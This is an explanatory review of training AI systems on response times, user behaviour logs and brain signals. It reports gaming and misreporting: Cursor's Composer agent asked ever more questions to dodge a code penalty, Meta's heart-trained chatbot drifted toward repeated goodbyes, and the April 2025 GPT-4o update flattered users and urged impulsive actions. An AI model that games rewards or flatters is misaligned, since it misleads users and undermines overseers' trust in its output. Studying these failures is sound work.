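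Echenique and colleagues turn this into a formula that weights each choice by its speed. With a boundary of 1, a choice made in 0.25 time units gets a weight of about 3, one made in 0.5 units gets 1, and one made in 2 units gets almost 0. They prove that the weighted average approaches the true average preference as data accumulate, even if each person is anonymous and makes only one choice. The boundary doesn't have to be known in advance because it can be inferred from the fastest responses.

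*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) reaches a related result for models that have to adapt to a new person from a few examples. They need response times as well as choices to be able to adapt to every possible person. Response times help because, in the formulas above, the average choice divided by the average time equals v / b, which is proportional to the difference in value (counting a choice of A as +1 and B as −1). *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) uses the same relationship to learn from fewer comparisons, with a training method designed so that small errors in modelling the times don't distort the learned reward.

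These results depend on people behaving as the model assumes. Echenique and colleagues assume in their main result that everyone has the same boundary. A cautious person with a high boundary answers slowly even when they care a great deal, so the formula would give that person's vote too little weight. The team tested the method on simulated data and on people choosing between money now and more money later. The weighted estimate came close to one calculated with the boundary known in advance, while the estimate from choices alone stayed biased however much data was used. However, reading two chatbot answers can take minutes, much longer than reading two sums of money.

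### When a quick choice means something else

When people compare texts, reading takes up most of the time. People chose 0.8 seconds faster between the easiest pair of bars than between the hardest, and one extra sentence takes longer than that to read. When a choice takes 419 seconds, as it did for CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators, differences in length, reading speed and interruptions will easily hide a second or two of hesitation. Some versions of the drift-diffusion model subtract a fixed time for taking in the options, but reading time varies.

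A fast choice can also be careless. A labeller paid per answer may click without reading, and a method that treats faster choices as stronger preferences would give these random choices the most weight. It would also give heavy weight to a quick choice of the longer or better formatted answer. In Xing's terms, the response time makes a strong default look like a strong preference.

Xing suggests that response times could distinguish a true near-tie from a large difference that people failed to notice. The bar experiment doesn't test this, because the difference was always visible. Response time measures the difference a person perceives. If a rater doesn't know that a legal answer relies on a repealed law, evidence accumulates as slowly as it would for two equally good answers, and the rater takes just as long. Response time would help with hidden flaws only if people sensed that something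 was wrong and slowed down to look for it.

### Simulated and real response times in ResponseRank

*ResponseRank*, a training method from December 2025, tries to avoid most of these problems by using only the order of response times. It groups choices whose times should be comparable, such as those made by one annotator. It then sorts each group from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give faster choices larger score gaps.

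Suppose an annotator made a fast choice and a slow one, and the reward model's score gaps for them are s₁ and s₂. The method treats the result as a race between the two gaps and a fixed value of 0:

probability = exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + 1) × exp(s₂) / (exp(s₂) + 1)

Training raises this probability. It is 49% if the fast choice has a gap of 2 and the slow one a gap of 1, and 22% if the gaps are reversed. A Bradley–Terry model would fit both cases equally well, since it gets both choices right either way. Including the value of 0 accounts for the direction of each choice, because a gap below zero would mean that the model scores the rejected answer higher. With only one choice in a group, the method is identical to Bradley–Terry.

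*ResponseRank* tested its method on simulated choices and response times, generated from invented items with known values, and made some simulated annotators faster than others. The method matched the accuracy of Bradley–Terry with 61% to 83% of the data. Shuffling the times made it clearly worse, so the improvement came from the times. But the simulations built in a link between response speed and preference strength, so they show only that the method can use such a link where one exists.

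It performed poorly with real response times. The test used MultiPref, the public dataset with four annotations per comparison, in which 227 crowdworkers judged chatbot answers. The researchers conclude that response time wasn't a useful sign of preference strength in this dataset. They suspect this is because the recorded time included extra questions, which asked workers to say how strong their preference was, rate the answers on several qualities and justify their choices. That explanation is plausible but untested, and long reading times could have made response time uninformative even without the extra questions.

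The same method did improve results when it ranked comparisons by how many of the four annotators agreed. Its reward model scored 3.0 points higher than Bradley–Terry on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, and matched Bradley–Terry's final score with about 30% fewer pairs. This did not reduce labelling, because measuring agreement took four judgements per pair while Bradley–Terry used one, so 70% of the pairs required 2.8 times as many judgements. The result shows that information about preference strength is useful, but it does not show that response time provides that information.

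### Asking instead of measuring

Developers can also ask people how strong their preferences are. Whitfill and Slocum's labellers needed little extra time to name a price, and Papadopoulos and colleagues' viewers reported their confidence with one key press. An eye tracker estimates the same confidence with 66% accuracy, so a developer would need a reason to use one instead of the key press.

Asking people how strongly they prefer a response doesn't always help either. MultiPref's annotators marked each preference as slight or clear. When *ResponseRank* used these marks instead of response times, it scored only 0.6 points higher than Bradley–Terry on RewardBench 2, a difference that could be chance. The marks still did better than the response times, and they had only two levels, which is much coarser than a price.

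Response time still has the advantage of being free to collect without an extra question. Echenique and colleagues point out that the standard preference datasets for language models don't yet record it. A fair test would need a labelling tool that logs when the person chooses, before any follow-up questions appear, along with the length of both answers and how far the person had scrolled. Researchers could then check whether hesitation predicts the prices people name for the same pairs.

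## What users do in ordinary use

Annotators produce response times only while they are paid to compare answers, but users of a released product leave a record without being paid. They press buttons, complain, edit, give up and come back, and the company's servers log much of this. Behavioural feedback is any such act that a developer treats as a judgement of an output. The table orders these acts from those that users most clearly intend as a judgement to those they least intend as one.

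| What the user does | Usual reading | What else it could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Presses a thumbs-up, thumbs-down or heart | Approval or disapproval | Thanks, or pleasure at being agreed with |
| Writes a correction | The answer was wrong or incomplete | The user has only now decided what they want |
| Edits the output | The edited part was poor | A personal touch |
| Asks for another answer | The answer wasn't good enough | Curiosity about the alternatives |
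| Accepts a suggestion | The suggestion was useful | It was a quick starting point for something else |
| Leaves | The problem is solved, or the user gave up | The phone rang |
| Comes back another day | The product is worth using | Habit, or an employer's choice of software |

Ratings and corrections are explicit feedback, while the acts further down the list are implicit signals. Research papers often call the whole list "implicit" because nobody recruited these users to judge anything.

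### From a log to a training example

To turn a log into training data, developers must detect an event, assign it to an output, infer a judgement from the event, and train on that judgement.

Even detecting a user's response requires deciding what counts as acceptance or rejection. RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment*, a recipe from an open-source training project, modifies a coding plug-in so that pressing Tab counts as accepting a suggestion. If the user types something else, or doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds, the plug-in reports a rejection. It therefore reports a rejection when a programmer spends 11 seconds reading a long suggestion, regardless of what they thought of it.

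Adobe Express, a design program, has an AI assistant that finds or makes designs for users. Measures of the assistant's success depend on which actions are counted and which session they are recorded under. *When Agentic Retrieval Fails Silently* (Liang, Agarwal and Cheruku, 2026) reports that either 7.6% or 40.5% of chat use led to a "meaningful action", depending on which actions counted. If a user asked the assistant for a design, left the chat and then exported the result, the software recorded the export under a new session. The old session looked abandoned, which inflated the chat's abandonment rate of 59.5%.

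Rephrasing a request also meant different things in the gallery and the chat. Users did it in 33.1% of cases in the gallery and 44.4% in the chat. A new search in the gallery usually means that the results were irrelevant, while a new request in the chat mostly means that the user has seen a design and wants to adjust it, for instance by making it bluer. The higher rate in the chat therefore does not necessarily mean that it performed worse. *Learning through Discernment* (2026), which studies a small model that learns from its users' reactions as it works, likewise assumes that a reaction needs interpreting before a model can learn from it.

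### Accepted and rejected code

Code editors offer the shortest route from an act to a reward. Cursor, an AI code editor, has a feature called Tab that predicts the programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how the company trained it on users' responses in 2025. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

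0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns an average reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance loses 0.15, so the model learns to stay silent when the chance is below 25%. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's length. Users' key presses determine the chance of acceptance, but the developers set the 25% threshold. It expresses how many interruptions one useful suggestion is worth, which no single key press can show.

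The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both models had the same number of opportunities to make suggestions, the total number accepted rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the benefit was mainly fewer interruptions.

Cursor's training method needs user responses to the current model's suggestions, so the company released a new version and collected data on it every 1.5 to 2 hours. Because it handled more than 400 million requests a day, it didn't have to pause training to wait for labellers. The online methods in DeepMind's experiment would have to pause if they used real people.

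Programmers may accept a suggestion and later delete or change it, so GitHub's *The road to better completions* counts the characters they accept and keep. This count rose by 20% with a new model for the Copilot assistant, while the acceptance rate rose by 12%. Keeping a suggestion is stronger evidence than accepting it, although programmers also keep bugs they haven't noticed.

Cursor later extended the approach to Composer, an agent that carries out longer programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor released a new version as often as every five hours. In live tests, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. The agent also responded 10.3% faster, so part of the drop in complaints may be due to shorter waits. The post gives no margins of error.

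Composer's training also exposed two mistakes in how Cursor treated missing feedback. First, the team had discarded examples in which the agent issued an invalid tool command. A failed task received a negative reward but a discarded one received none, so training encouraged invalid commands on tasks the agent would probably fail. The team fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. Second, part of the reward depended on the agent's edits, so the agent could avoid a penalty for bad code by asking the user a question instead of editing. It asked more and more questions and edited less until the team changed the reward.

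### What users write back

Chatbot users can't press Tab to accept a response, as programmers do with code completions, and most of the evidence of how they reacted is in their next message. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to classify user messages from WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations from people who got free access in return for sharing their logs. Of all user messages, 27% opened a conversation, 40% made a new request, 27% tried again with some feedback, 5% repeated the request without feedback, and only 1.25% expressed praise.

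Complaints vary in how much they reveal. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) use four categories: the user rephrases the request, points out that the answer is wrong, explains how to correct it, or asks for something that was missing. They read 109 conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection from Chatbot Arena, and labelled every message after the first. In WildChat, 30 of 34 second messages contained feedback, as did 85 of 86 messages from the fifth onwards. Jin and colleagues, who used GPT-4o to count feedback, found it in less than half of all follow-up messages. Liu, Zhang and Choi's small sample may explain some of the difference, as may a looser definition of feedback.

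Satisfied users rarely say so. *ThoughtTrace* (2026) collected people's unspoken thoughts during real conversations with AI systems, and 72% of their reactions to answers were plain approval. The rest were mostly specific complaints about relevance (12%), presentation (6%) or scope (6%). The people and models differ from those in WildChat, but the contrast with its 1.25% praise suggests that approval is common but mostly unspoken, so a developer who trains only on messages with feedback learns mainly from failures.

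Those failures are hard to find automatically. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini label whole conversations, it found only 36% of the messages they had marked as feedback, and 61% of its flags were correct. Their own labels were also only a reader's impression of what the user felt.

Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fluent Responses*, had better calibration labels because users had marked which ChatGPT answers dissatisfied them. The data covered 107 conversations and 824 user messages, and 17.8% of the messages followed a marked answer. The team scored each decoder by its precision, averaged over stricter and looser thresholds for raising an alarm. Guessing scores 17.8%, the best decoder scored 33.2%, and GPT-5.1 without further training scored about 26%.

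A small language model scored 33.1% when given only the user's reply and 32.0% when given only the chatbot's answer, a difference well within the noise. So for this decoder, the reply added almost nothing to the information in the answer. The team also allowed messages from one conversation to appear in both the training and the test data, which can inflate scores, as it does when EEG recordings from one person appear in both.

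Some replies make sense only in light of an earlier message. One user asked for an Instagram bio for a watch shop, received it and replied "SHORTER". Adding the user's previous message improved decoders that look for unusual messages, in one case raising the score from 20.0% to 32.8%. A sudden change in how someone writes may be a better sign of irritation than the words themselves.

### Training on complaints

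Liu and colleagues tested whether complaints help a model to learn. They took conversations in which the user had complained and had GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than those in the logs, write a new answer to the original request. In one version, it saw the complaint. In another, it started afresh. They then trained two models of 7 billion parameters on 20,000 new answers of each kind, and compared this with a method that uses only whether the feedback was positive or negative. These are the results for WildChat, with GPT-4 as judge:

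| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Praise and complaints as plus and minus | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that led to complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same, written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

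The complaints helped on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions written by people. But they did harm on WildBench, which has longer and more demanding requests from real users, and new answers to random requests worked best there. One explanation Liu and colleagues offer is that WildBench requests are already precise, so a model trained to supply what users left unsaid may follow them less closely.

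In September 2026, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend replied with *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, which argued that the feedback works but the AI judges fail to detect its effect. They made small changes to good answers to create known flaws, for example by removing the condition from a database command so that it deleted every account instead of only the inactive ones. A model then revised each answer with or without a simulated complaint. They also ran the test on 1,000 real complaints.

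| Model and data | Flaw fixed without the complaint | Flaw fixed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, damaged answers | 86% | 96% |
| Qwen3-8B, damaged answers | 43% | 78% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, real complaints | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B, real complaints | 26% | 53% |

In a further test, a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged which revision was better in the real cases where only the revision made with the complaint had fixed the problem. It saw the request but not the complaint, and it chose the fixed answer only 34% of the time for Gemini 3 Flash's revisions and 54% for Qwen's.

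This fits part of Liu and colleagues' evidence. When their reward model was given only the original request, answers written with the complaint in view beat fresh answers 19% of the time. When it was also given the complaint, the figure rose to 48%, which is still no advantage. The fix rates are also less reliable for real complaints than for damaged answers, because they depend on an AI judge that agreed well with people on the damaged answers (a kappa of 0.81) but poorly on the real complaints (0.24). A model can also be expected to address a complaint more often when it has been given that complaint.

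The disagreement is partly about whether the feedback should train a general model or one user's assistant. Gemini 3 Flash classed only 47.9% of the real complaints as relevant to everyone who might ask the same question. If a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan, the first recipe was wrong for that user but fine for most others. The complaint is therefore good training data for that user's own assistant but not for a general model.

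Jin and colleagues trained a model to tailor its answers to individual users. They summarised each person's past conversations in a short profile, had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite answers in response to follow-up messages, and trained it to prefer the rewrite to the original, given the profile. An AI judge compared each model's answers with ChatGPT's originals. The untrained model won 32.5% of comparisons, a model trained on rewrites made without the user's feedback won 46.3%, and one trained on rewrites made with that feedback won 52.0%. Most of the gain therefore came from rewriting and training, and about 6 points came from using the feedback. In a separate study, ten people preferred the trained model's answers to the untrained model's 72.6% of the time.

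These gains depended on using a reward model to screen out poor rewrites. The team reports an improvement of 23.4 points with this filtering and 2.5 points without it. Reward models usually learn from comparisons, so this way of learning from conversations may still rely on the rankings it was meant to replace.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, avoid rewriting and reward models altogether. Their method calculates how probable each token of the original answer was, then calculates it again with the user's next message added to the prompt. The training signal for each token is

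log(probability with the next message / probability without it)

In one example, a user asks for a yes or no answer to whether water is wet. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user objects that they wanted only one word. Suppose the model gives the comma a probability of 0.6 before seeing the objection and 0.06 after. The comma's signal is −2.3, so training makes the model less likely to continue past "YES". If the probability of "YES" rises from 0.5 to 0.6, its signal is +0.18. An unrelated next message barely changes the probabilities, so it has almost no effect on training.

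Training Qwen3-8B on about 14,000 WildChat conversations selected for containing feedback improved its performance on all the main tests. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. Training on the same number of randomly chosen conversations raised it only to 50.7% and slightly reduced performance on hard technical prompts. The selected conversations came from a filter that kept roughly 3% of WildChat. A company has enough logs to discard 97% of them, but choosing which to keep again requires judging what users meant.

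Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that the method can't tell a sincere correction from an attempt to push the model into unsafe behaviour. Liu and colleagues found such attempts among the positive feedback. In both of their collections, requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic on average than random ones, and some users praised the model for complying with requests it should have refused.

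### Hearts as a reward

Ratings don't need interpreting as messages do, but few users give them. Users of Meta's AI chatbot can hold a finger on a message and choose a heart, but they do this for only about 0.1% of messages. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million of the chatbot's messages to predict which would receive a heart. They raised the share of messages with hearts in the training data to 10% and labelled the rest 0, so the model learned to treat the absence of a heart like disapproval. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the average predicted score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts each version received.

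The team then used the prediction as a reward alongside others for helpfulness and safety, and tested the resulting versions on live users, with at least a million prompts for each.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | (baseline) | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

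The 28% rise is small in absolute terms, at 280 more hearts per million messages. The 95% interval for the 9.7% rise runs from under 1% to about 19%, and is calculated as if every prompt were independent, even though one user can send many.

People often add a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. Training on hearts therefore favoured messages that resemble endings. The version that gave hearts the most weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, and both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions. Responses also became more cheerful, and hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The reward model was poor at telling accurate answers from inaccurate ones.

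Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because hearts were associated with people returning. If the share of a new user's first-day messages that received hearts was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the person was still active in the second week were 8% higher. The figure for thumbs-up was 5%. People who like the product may both give more hearts and return more often. Even if hearts caused people to return, raising the average rate from 0.1% to 0.128% would increase those odds by only about 0.02%. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that more hearts meant more lasting satisfaction.

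### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI learned from ratings at a much larger scale. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The updated model was markedly sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. On the night of Sunday 27 April, the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

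The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of memory, fresher data, and an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the ratings probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It also said that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

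User ratings also informed the decision to release the model. Before a release, OpenAI tries a new model on a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. For this model, the results were positive, as were those of the company's automated tests, none of which measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it and later called that the wrong decision. The trial wasn't an independent check on the training, because both relied on what users liked in the moment. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, a model trained on those ratings will flatter more and then do well in a trial that counts them.

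In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is harder to learn from. Han and colleagues warn that signals such as retention are difficult to predict from a model's responses, because many other things affect whether someone returns.

### Does behaviour reveal preference?

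Economists infer what people want from what they choose, an approach called revealed preference. Applying it to usage logs requires three assumptions: people choose what they want, the logged action is a response to the output, and the user understood the options. If all three hold, the action is evidence that the output served the user. It may be better evidence than an annotator's guess, because the user knows the goal and lives with the result.

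The premise that people choose what they want is weakest for products that compete for attention. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform that tries to make its users better off but observes only their engagement (how much they use it). The users make choices in the moment that conflict with what they want on reflection. In the model, people can get very little from long sessions, and changes to the platform can raise engagement steadily until users suddenly quit.

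Suppose someone watches 20 clips an evening. On reflection, they value each clip at 1 point, minus half a point for the time it takes, for a total of 10. The platform switches to more gripping clips worth 0.3 points each, and the person watches 40. Engagement has doubled, but the total is now −8. If the platform had instead found better clips, worth 1.2 points each, and the person had watched 25, the total would have been 17.5. Engagement rises in both cases, so the platform can't use it to tell which change it has made. Kleinberg and colleagues prove more generally that when a change in content raises engagement, users may end up happier or less happy, depending on the change.

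In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, a preregistered study, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared the tweets selected by Twitter's engagement-based algorithm with those in a newest-first feed. The algorithm amplified emotionally charged tweets that were hostile to the other political side, and users said these tweets made them feel worse about that side. Users did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm chose for them.

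Ranking tweets by what users said they wanted reduced angry and partisan content, but it may also have shown people more of what they already believed. Stated preferences have their own bias. Users gave GPT-4o's responses a thumbs-up deliberately, yet those ratings still rewarded agreement. Asking people for their judgment helps with impulsive choices but doesn't make them better at noticing flattery.

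The conflict is probably smaller for someone using a coding assistant to finish a task than for someone scrolling a feed. A programmer who deletes a suggestion has little reason to act against their own interests. Using a chatbot for company is more like scrolling a feed, and Meta's hearts rose most in this kind of use.

The premise that the act responds to the output fails most often for the least deliberate acts. Take leaving a conversation after one answer. Suppose 60% of satisfied users leave because they have what they came for, and 50% of dissatisfied users leave because they have given up. Before seeing what a user does, the developer thinks satisfaction is as likely as not. When the user leaves, the chance that they were satisfied becomes

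0.6 / (0.6 + 0.5) = 0.545

or about 55%. When the user stays, it falls to 44%. Each observation carries about 0.007 bits, so the developer needs around 140 of them to get one bit.

A company with millions of conversations can measure precisely how many users leave after one answer, but that rate alone doesn't show whether users are more satisfied. Suppose 60% of satisfied users and 50% of dissatisfied users leave after one answer. If satisfaction rises from 70% to 80%, departures rise from 57% to 58%, a difference that is easy to detect with a million conversations for each version of a model. But suppose satisfaction stays at 70% and the new version is so tiresome that 55% of dissatisfied users give up at once. Departures then rise to 58.5%, more than they did when satisfaction improved. To rule this out, the company would have to ask some users of each version whether they were satisfied.

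Whether a user understood the options is the hardest thing to check from a log. A user who accepts an answer has usually seen only that one, so accepting it shows only that it seemed better than nothing or than trying again. The user may also have misjudged it. Someone who asks about a tenant's rights, receives a confident answer based on a repealed law and says thank you leaves the same record as someone who received a correct answer. Liang and colleagues treat the confident wrong answer that nobody checks as a known blind spot of behavioural measures. They propose scoring what the system retrieved against relevance labels, whatever the user did next. Those labels have to come from people or an AI judge and be kept up to date.

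## Whether a signal tracks what the person intends

A tenant might sincerely thank a chatbot for a wrong answer about their rights. They are pleased, think the answer is good and want to stop there, but they came to find out what their rights actually are. A signal could measure their pleasure, approval or wish to stop perfectly and still be a poor guide to their intent. The case for implicit signals therefore depends on which of these a signal measures, and on whether an involuntary reaction is a better guide to intent than what the person says.

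### Reaction, judgement, present want and intent

A reaction, such as surprise, pleasure or effort, is what happens in someone's brain or body when they perceive an output. A present want is what they feel inclined to have the system do at that moment. Both differ from a judgement, which is a verdict on the output, and from intent, which takes the relevant facts into account.

Suppose a self-driving car brakes hard for a child who has run into the road. The jolt startles the passenger and produces a large brain response. A second later, she decides the car was right to stop. She is late for a train, so she also wishes the car would start moving again. But she intends to arrive without hurting anyone, even if she misses the train. A reward that penalised either her startle or her impatience would teach the car to brake less.

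Any two of the four can come apart:

| Pair | Example |
|---|---|
| Reaction and judgement | A correct emergency stop startles a passenger who approves of it |
| Reaction and present want | A robot's clumsy fall makes its owner laugh, but the owner wants it to stay upright |
| Reaction and intent | A false answer pleases a reader who wanted the truth |
| Judgement and present want | A writer agrees that a harsh review of their draft is fair, but would rather hear praise |
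| Judgement and intent | A programmer approves a script that passes every test, without noticing that it deletes the backups |
| Present want and intent | At midnight, someone wants their assistant to send a furious email; on reflection, they would want it held until morning |

Error responses and the P3 are reactions. A decoder trained on people's button presses estimates a judgement, and a programmer who accepts a code suggestion shows what they want at that moment. Intent is harder to measure because it depends partly on facts the person may not have. If a reader doesn't know that an answer is false, their brain activity may be the same as if it were true.

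### The argument from involuntariness

Researchers who favour brain signals believe these signals reflect what people want more closely than rankings do. Zhuang and colleagues call manual ranking "time-consuming and indirect". Poole and Lee suggest that error responses can stand in for a person's "subjective ground truth" about what is correct. *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning* adds that people can't always explain their evaluations. For example, someone may find a robot uncanny without being able to say why, but fMRI can detect the brain's response to a mismatch between how the robot looks and how it moves.

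Together, these claims suggest an argument in four steps:

1. Brain and body responses are involuntary.
2. The way people report their opinions therefore can't distort them.
3. They are therefore closer to what people want than stated preferences are.
4. Training on them therefore produces better aligned systems.

Brain responses are mostly involuntary, but clicks and edits are not. Even an involuntary response depends on what the person attends to and expects, and an experimenter can change both with a sentence of instructions.

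A recording avoids some errors in people's reports, such as softening criticism to be polite or favouring whichever answer came first. But a decoder needs calibration labels, which often come from reports. Suppose viewers sometimes press "satisfied" out of politeness. If their brain activity at those moments resembles dissatisfaction, training may average out the polite presses, and the decoder could become more accurate than its labels. If politeness has its own brain pattern, the decoder may learn to classify that pattern as satisfaction. Developers can avoid reports by taking labels from a script or an expert policy, but those labels don't record the viewer's opinion.

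The argument for involuntary signals is weakest where it assumes that an undistorted signal is closer to what the person wants. Politeness doesn't distort heart rate, for example, but heart rate isn't a preference. Reporting also gives people time to consider facts and purposes that played no part in their first reaction. If a passenger is startled when a car stops but then says it was right to stop, her report is closer to her intent. In other cases the reaction may be closer, as when someone says that a care robot is fine but tenses up whenever it reaches for them. Which is the better guide depends on the case, not just on whether the signal is involuntary.

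There is little direct evidence that these signals track what the person intends. Poole and Lee note that studies lack measures of alignment and mostly compare agents on performance, such as how quickly they learn. An agent's performance can improve without the agent doing the task the way the person intended.

### One response, many causes

Neuroscientists have long argued about how much brain activity reveals about what a person is thinking or feeling. Experimenters usually start with a known mental state and record the activity that goes with it. A decoder instead infers the mental state from the activity, which neuroscientists call reverse inference. Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, concluded that such inferences are not deductively valid but can still provide some information. They provide more when the activity is selective, meaning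 that it rarely occurs in other mental states.

*Inferring Mental States from Brain Data* (2025) gives the example of a brain pattern that researchers find in people who report anxiety. Someone who shows the pattern later is probably anxious only if other states don't produce it too.

A 2011 newspaper article argued that people literally love their iPhones, citing brain scans that showed activity in the insular cortex, a region folded deep inside the brain. Poldrack and 44 other neuroscientists replied in a letter to *The New York Times* that this activity could reflect several psychological processes. In studies of decision-making, insular activity accompanies negative emotions more often than positive ones.

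Bayes' rule shows what the inference requires:

P(mental state | activity) = P(activity | mental state) × P(mental state) / P(activity)

Laboratory studies mainly measure how often the activity follows the mental state. The developer needs to know how often the mental state is present when the activity occurs, which also depends on everything else that produces the activity. Suppose a decoder detects a response after 80% of surprising events and at no other time. In a laboratory where every surprise is a mistake by the robot, every detection marks a mistake. On a drive with 10 mistakes and 30 harmless surprises, the same decoder, working equally well, detects 8 of the mistakes and 24 of the harmless surprises, so only a quarter of its detections are mistakes.

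Defenders of decoding can reply that modern decoders use patterns across many electrodes and moments, which may be more selective than activity in one region. *Novelty is not surprise* (2021) offers some support. It found that novelty, surprise and reward each contributed separately to the EEG around 300 milliseconds after an event, so a single peak at that time could reflect any of them. But novelty also had an earlier effect, at around 200 milliseconds, so a decoder that uses the whole time course might partly separate the causes.

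The reply works best within a single setting. According to *Decoding brain activity using a large-scale probabilistic functional-anatomical atlas of human cognition* (2017), decoding studies had typically achieved high accuracy by focusing on a narrow set of states or tasks, and there was little evidence that what their decoders learned would carry over to new people, research sites or experimental designs. A general assistant would need a decoder that carries over in this way, though a factory robot with one job and one operator might not.

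### Whether a response means good or bad

A decoder can detect a response reliably while the researcher is wrong about what it means. In the driving study, Zhuang and colleagues gave a large P3 a negative weight because it followed danger. *You Have Reached Your Destination* (Wirth, Toth and Arvaneh, 2020) linked a larger P3 to success. Ten people watched a cursor move along a row of squares towards a target, and their P3 was larger when the cursor reached the target than when it only moved closer. Decoders fitted to each person distinguished these two kinds of correct move 66.5% of the time, and 68.0% in a second dataset. Arrivals were also rarer than other correct moves, so the larger response may reflect rarity as well as success.

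Researchers have a similar dispute about the feedback-related negativity, a dip in the EEG about 250 milliseconds after a person learns the result of an action. They first thought it meant that the result was worse than expected. Huang and Yu (2014), in *The feedback-related negativity reflects “more or less” prediction error*, compared outcomes in which people either received or escaped a gain or a loss:

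| Outcome | Good or bad for the person? | Size of the dip |
|---|---|---|
| A gain arrives | Good | Smaller |
| The gain fails to arrive | Bad | Larger |
| A loss arrives | Bad | Smaller |
| The loss fails to arrive | Good | Larger |

In *Neural Activities Underlying the Feedback Express Salience Prediction Errors*, Gu, Hu and colleagues (2016) describe a continuing disagreement between theories in which the dip depends on value and those in which any broken expectation produces it. They tested the question with money and painful electric shocks. In their experiment, the dip depended on whether people got less of something than they expected, even if they didn't want it. An agent that learned to avoid causing the dip would therefore deliver gains, but also losses it could have prevented.

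The same question applies to people's brain responses to their own mistakes. *On the Comparison Between the Nc/CRN and the Ne/ERN* (2022), a review, points out that mistakes are rare in most experiments, so a bad result is usually also unexpected. It discusses data in which responses to correct actions grew when those actions were unexpected, while responses to errors shrank. This favours the expectation theory, but only if the responses to correct actions and to errors are the same component.

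For robots, the most relevant evidence comes from studies of people watching someone else act. In *Effects of trait empathy and expectation on the processing of observed actions*, Albrecht and Bellebaum (2020) used a game in which a player tracks a ball hidden under one of two moving shells. Observers could always see the ball, and in some rounds they saw it switch shells without the player noticing, so they expected the player to choose wrongly. In an earlier experiment by the same group, the observers' "error" response was larger when a tricked player happened to choose correctly than when the player made the expected mistake.

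The observers might instead have been responding on the player's behalf, since a tricked player who points to the right shell has made a mistake from their own point of view. To test this, Albrecht and Bellebaum added rounds in which the shells moved more than three times as fast. Observers knew that the player would have to guess more often, which weakened the observers' expectations without changing which choices were mistakes. The response again depended on what the observers expected. A robot that learned from this response could be penalised for succeeding when its owner had expected it to fail.

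One reply is that some part of the signal may still distinguish good from bad. *Action or Stimulus* (2026) describes an analysis that split the response to feedback into a negative component, which was the same with or without a reward, and a positive one, which appeared only with rewards. But the paper says that the exact nature of the feedback-related negativity "remains unclear".

Researchers can also design a task so that the response expresses a judgement, as Luo and colleagues did when they had viewers silently choose between two clips. Poole and Lee report that the decoder was right only 67% of the time, yet for most participants the agents learned almost as well as from stated preferences. This design makes the signal's meaning much clearer, but it still requires most of the effort of giving a ranking.

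### What a quick reaction leaves out

An error response is over within about half a second, but CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators needed seven minutes to compare two long answers. A reader who is still on the first paragraph can't react to a contradiction in the tenth. Recording for the full seven minutes would help catch reactions to later paragraphs, but not to consequences that appear only a month later, such as a pension plan running out of money.

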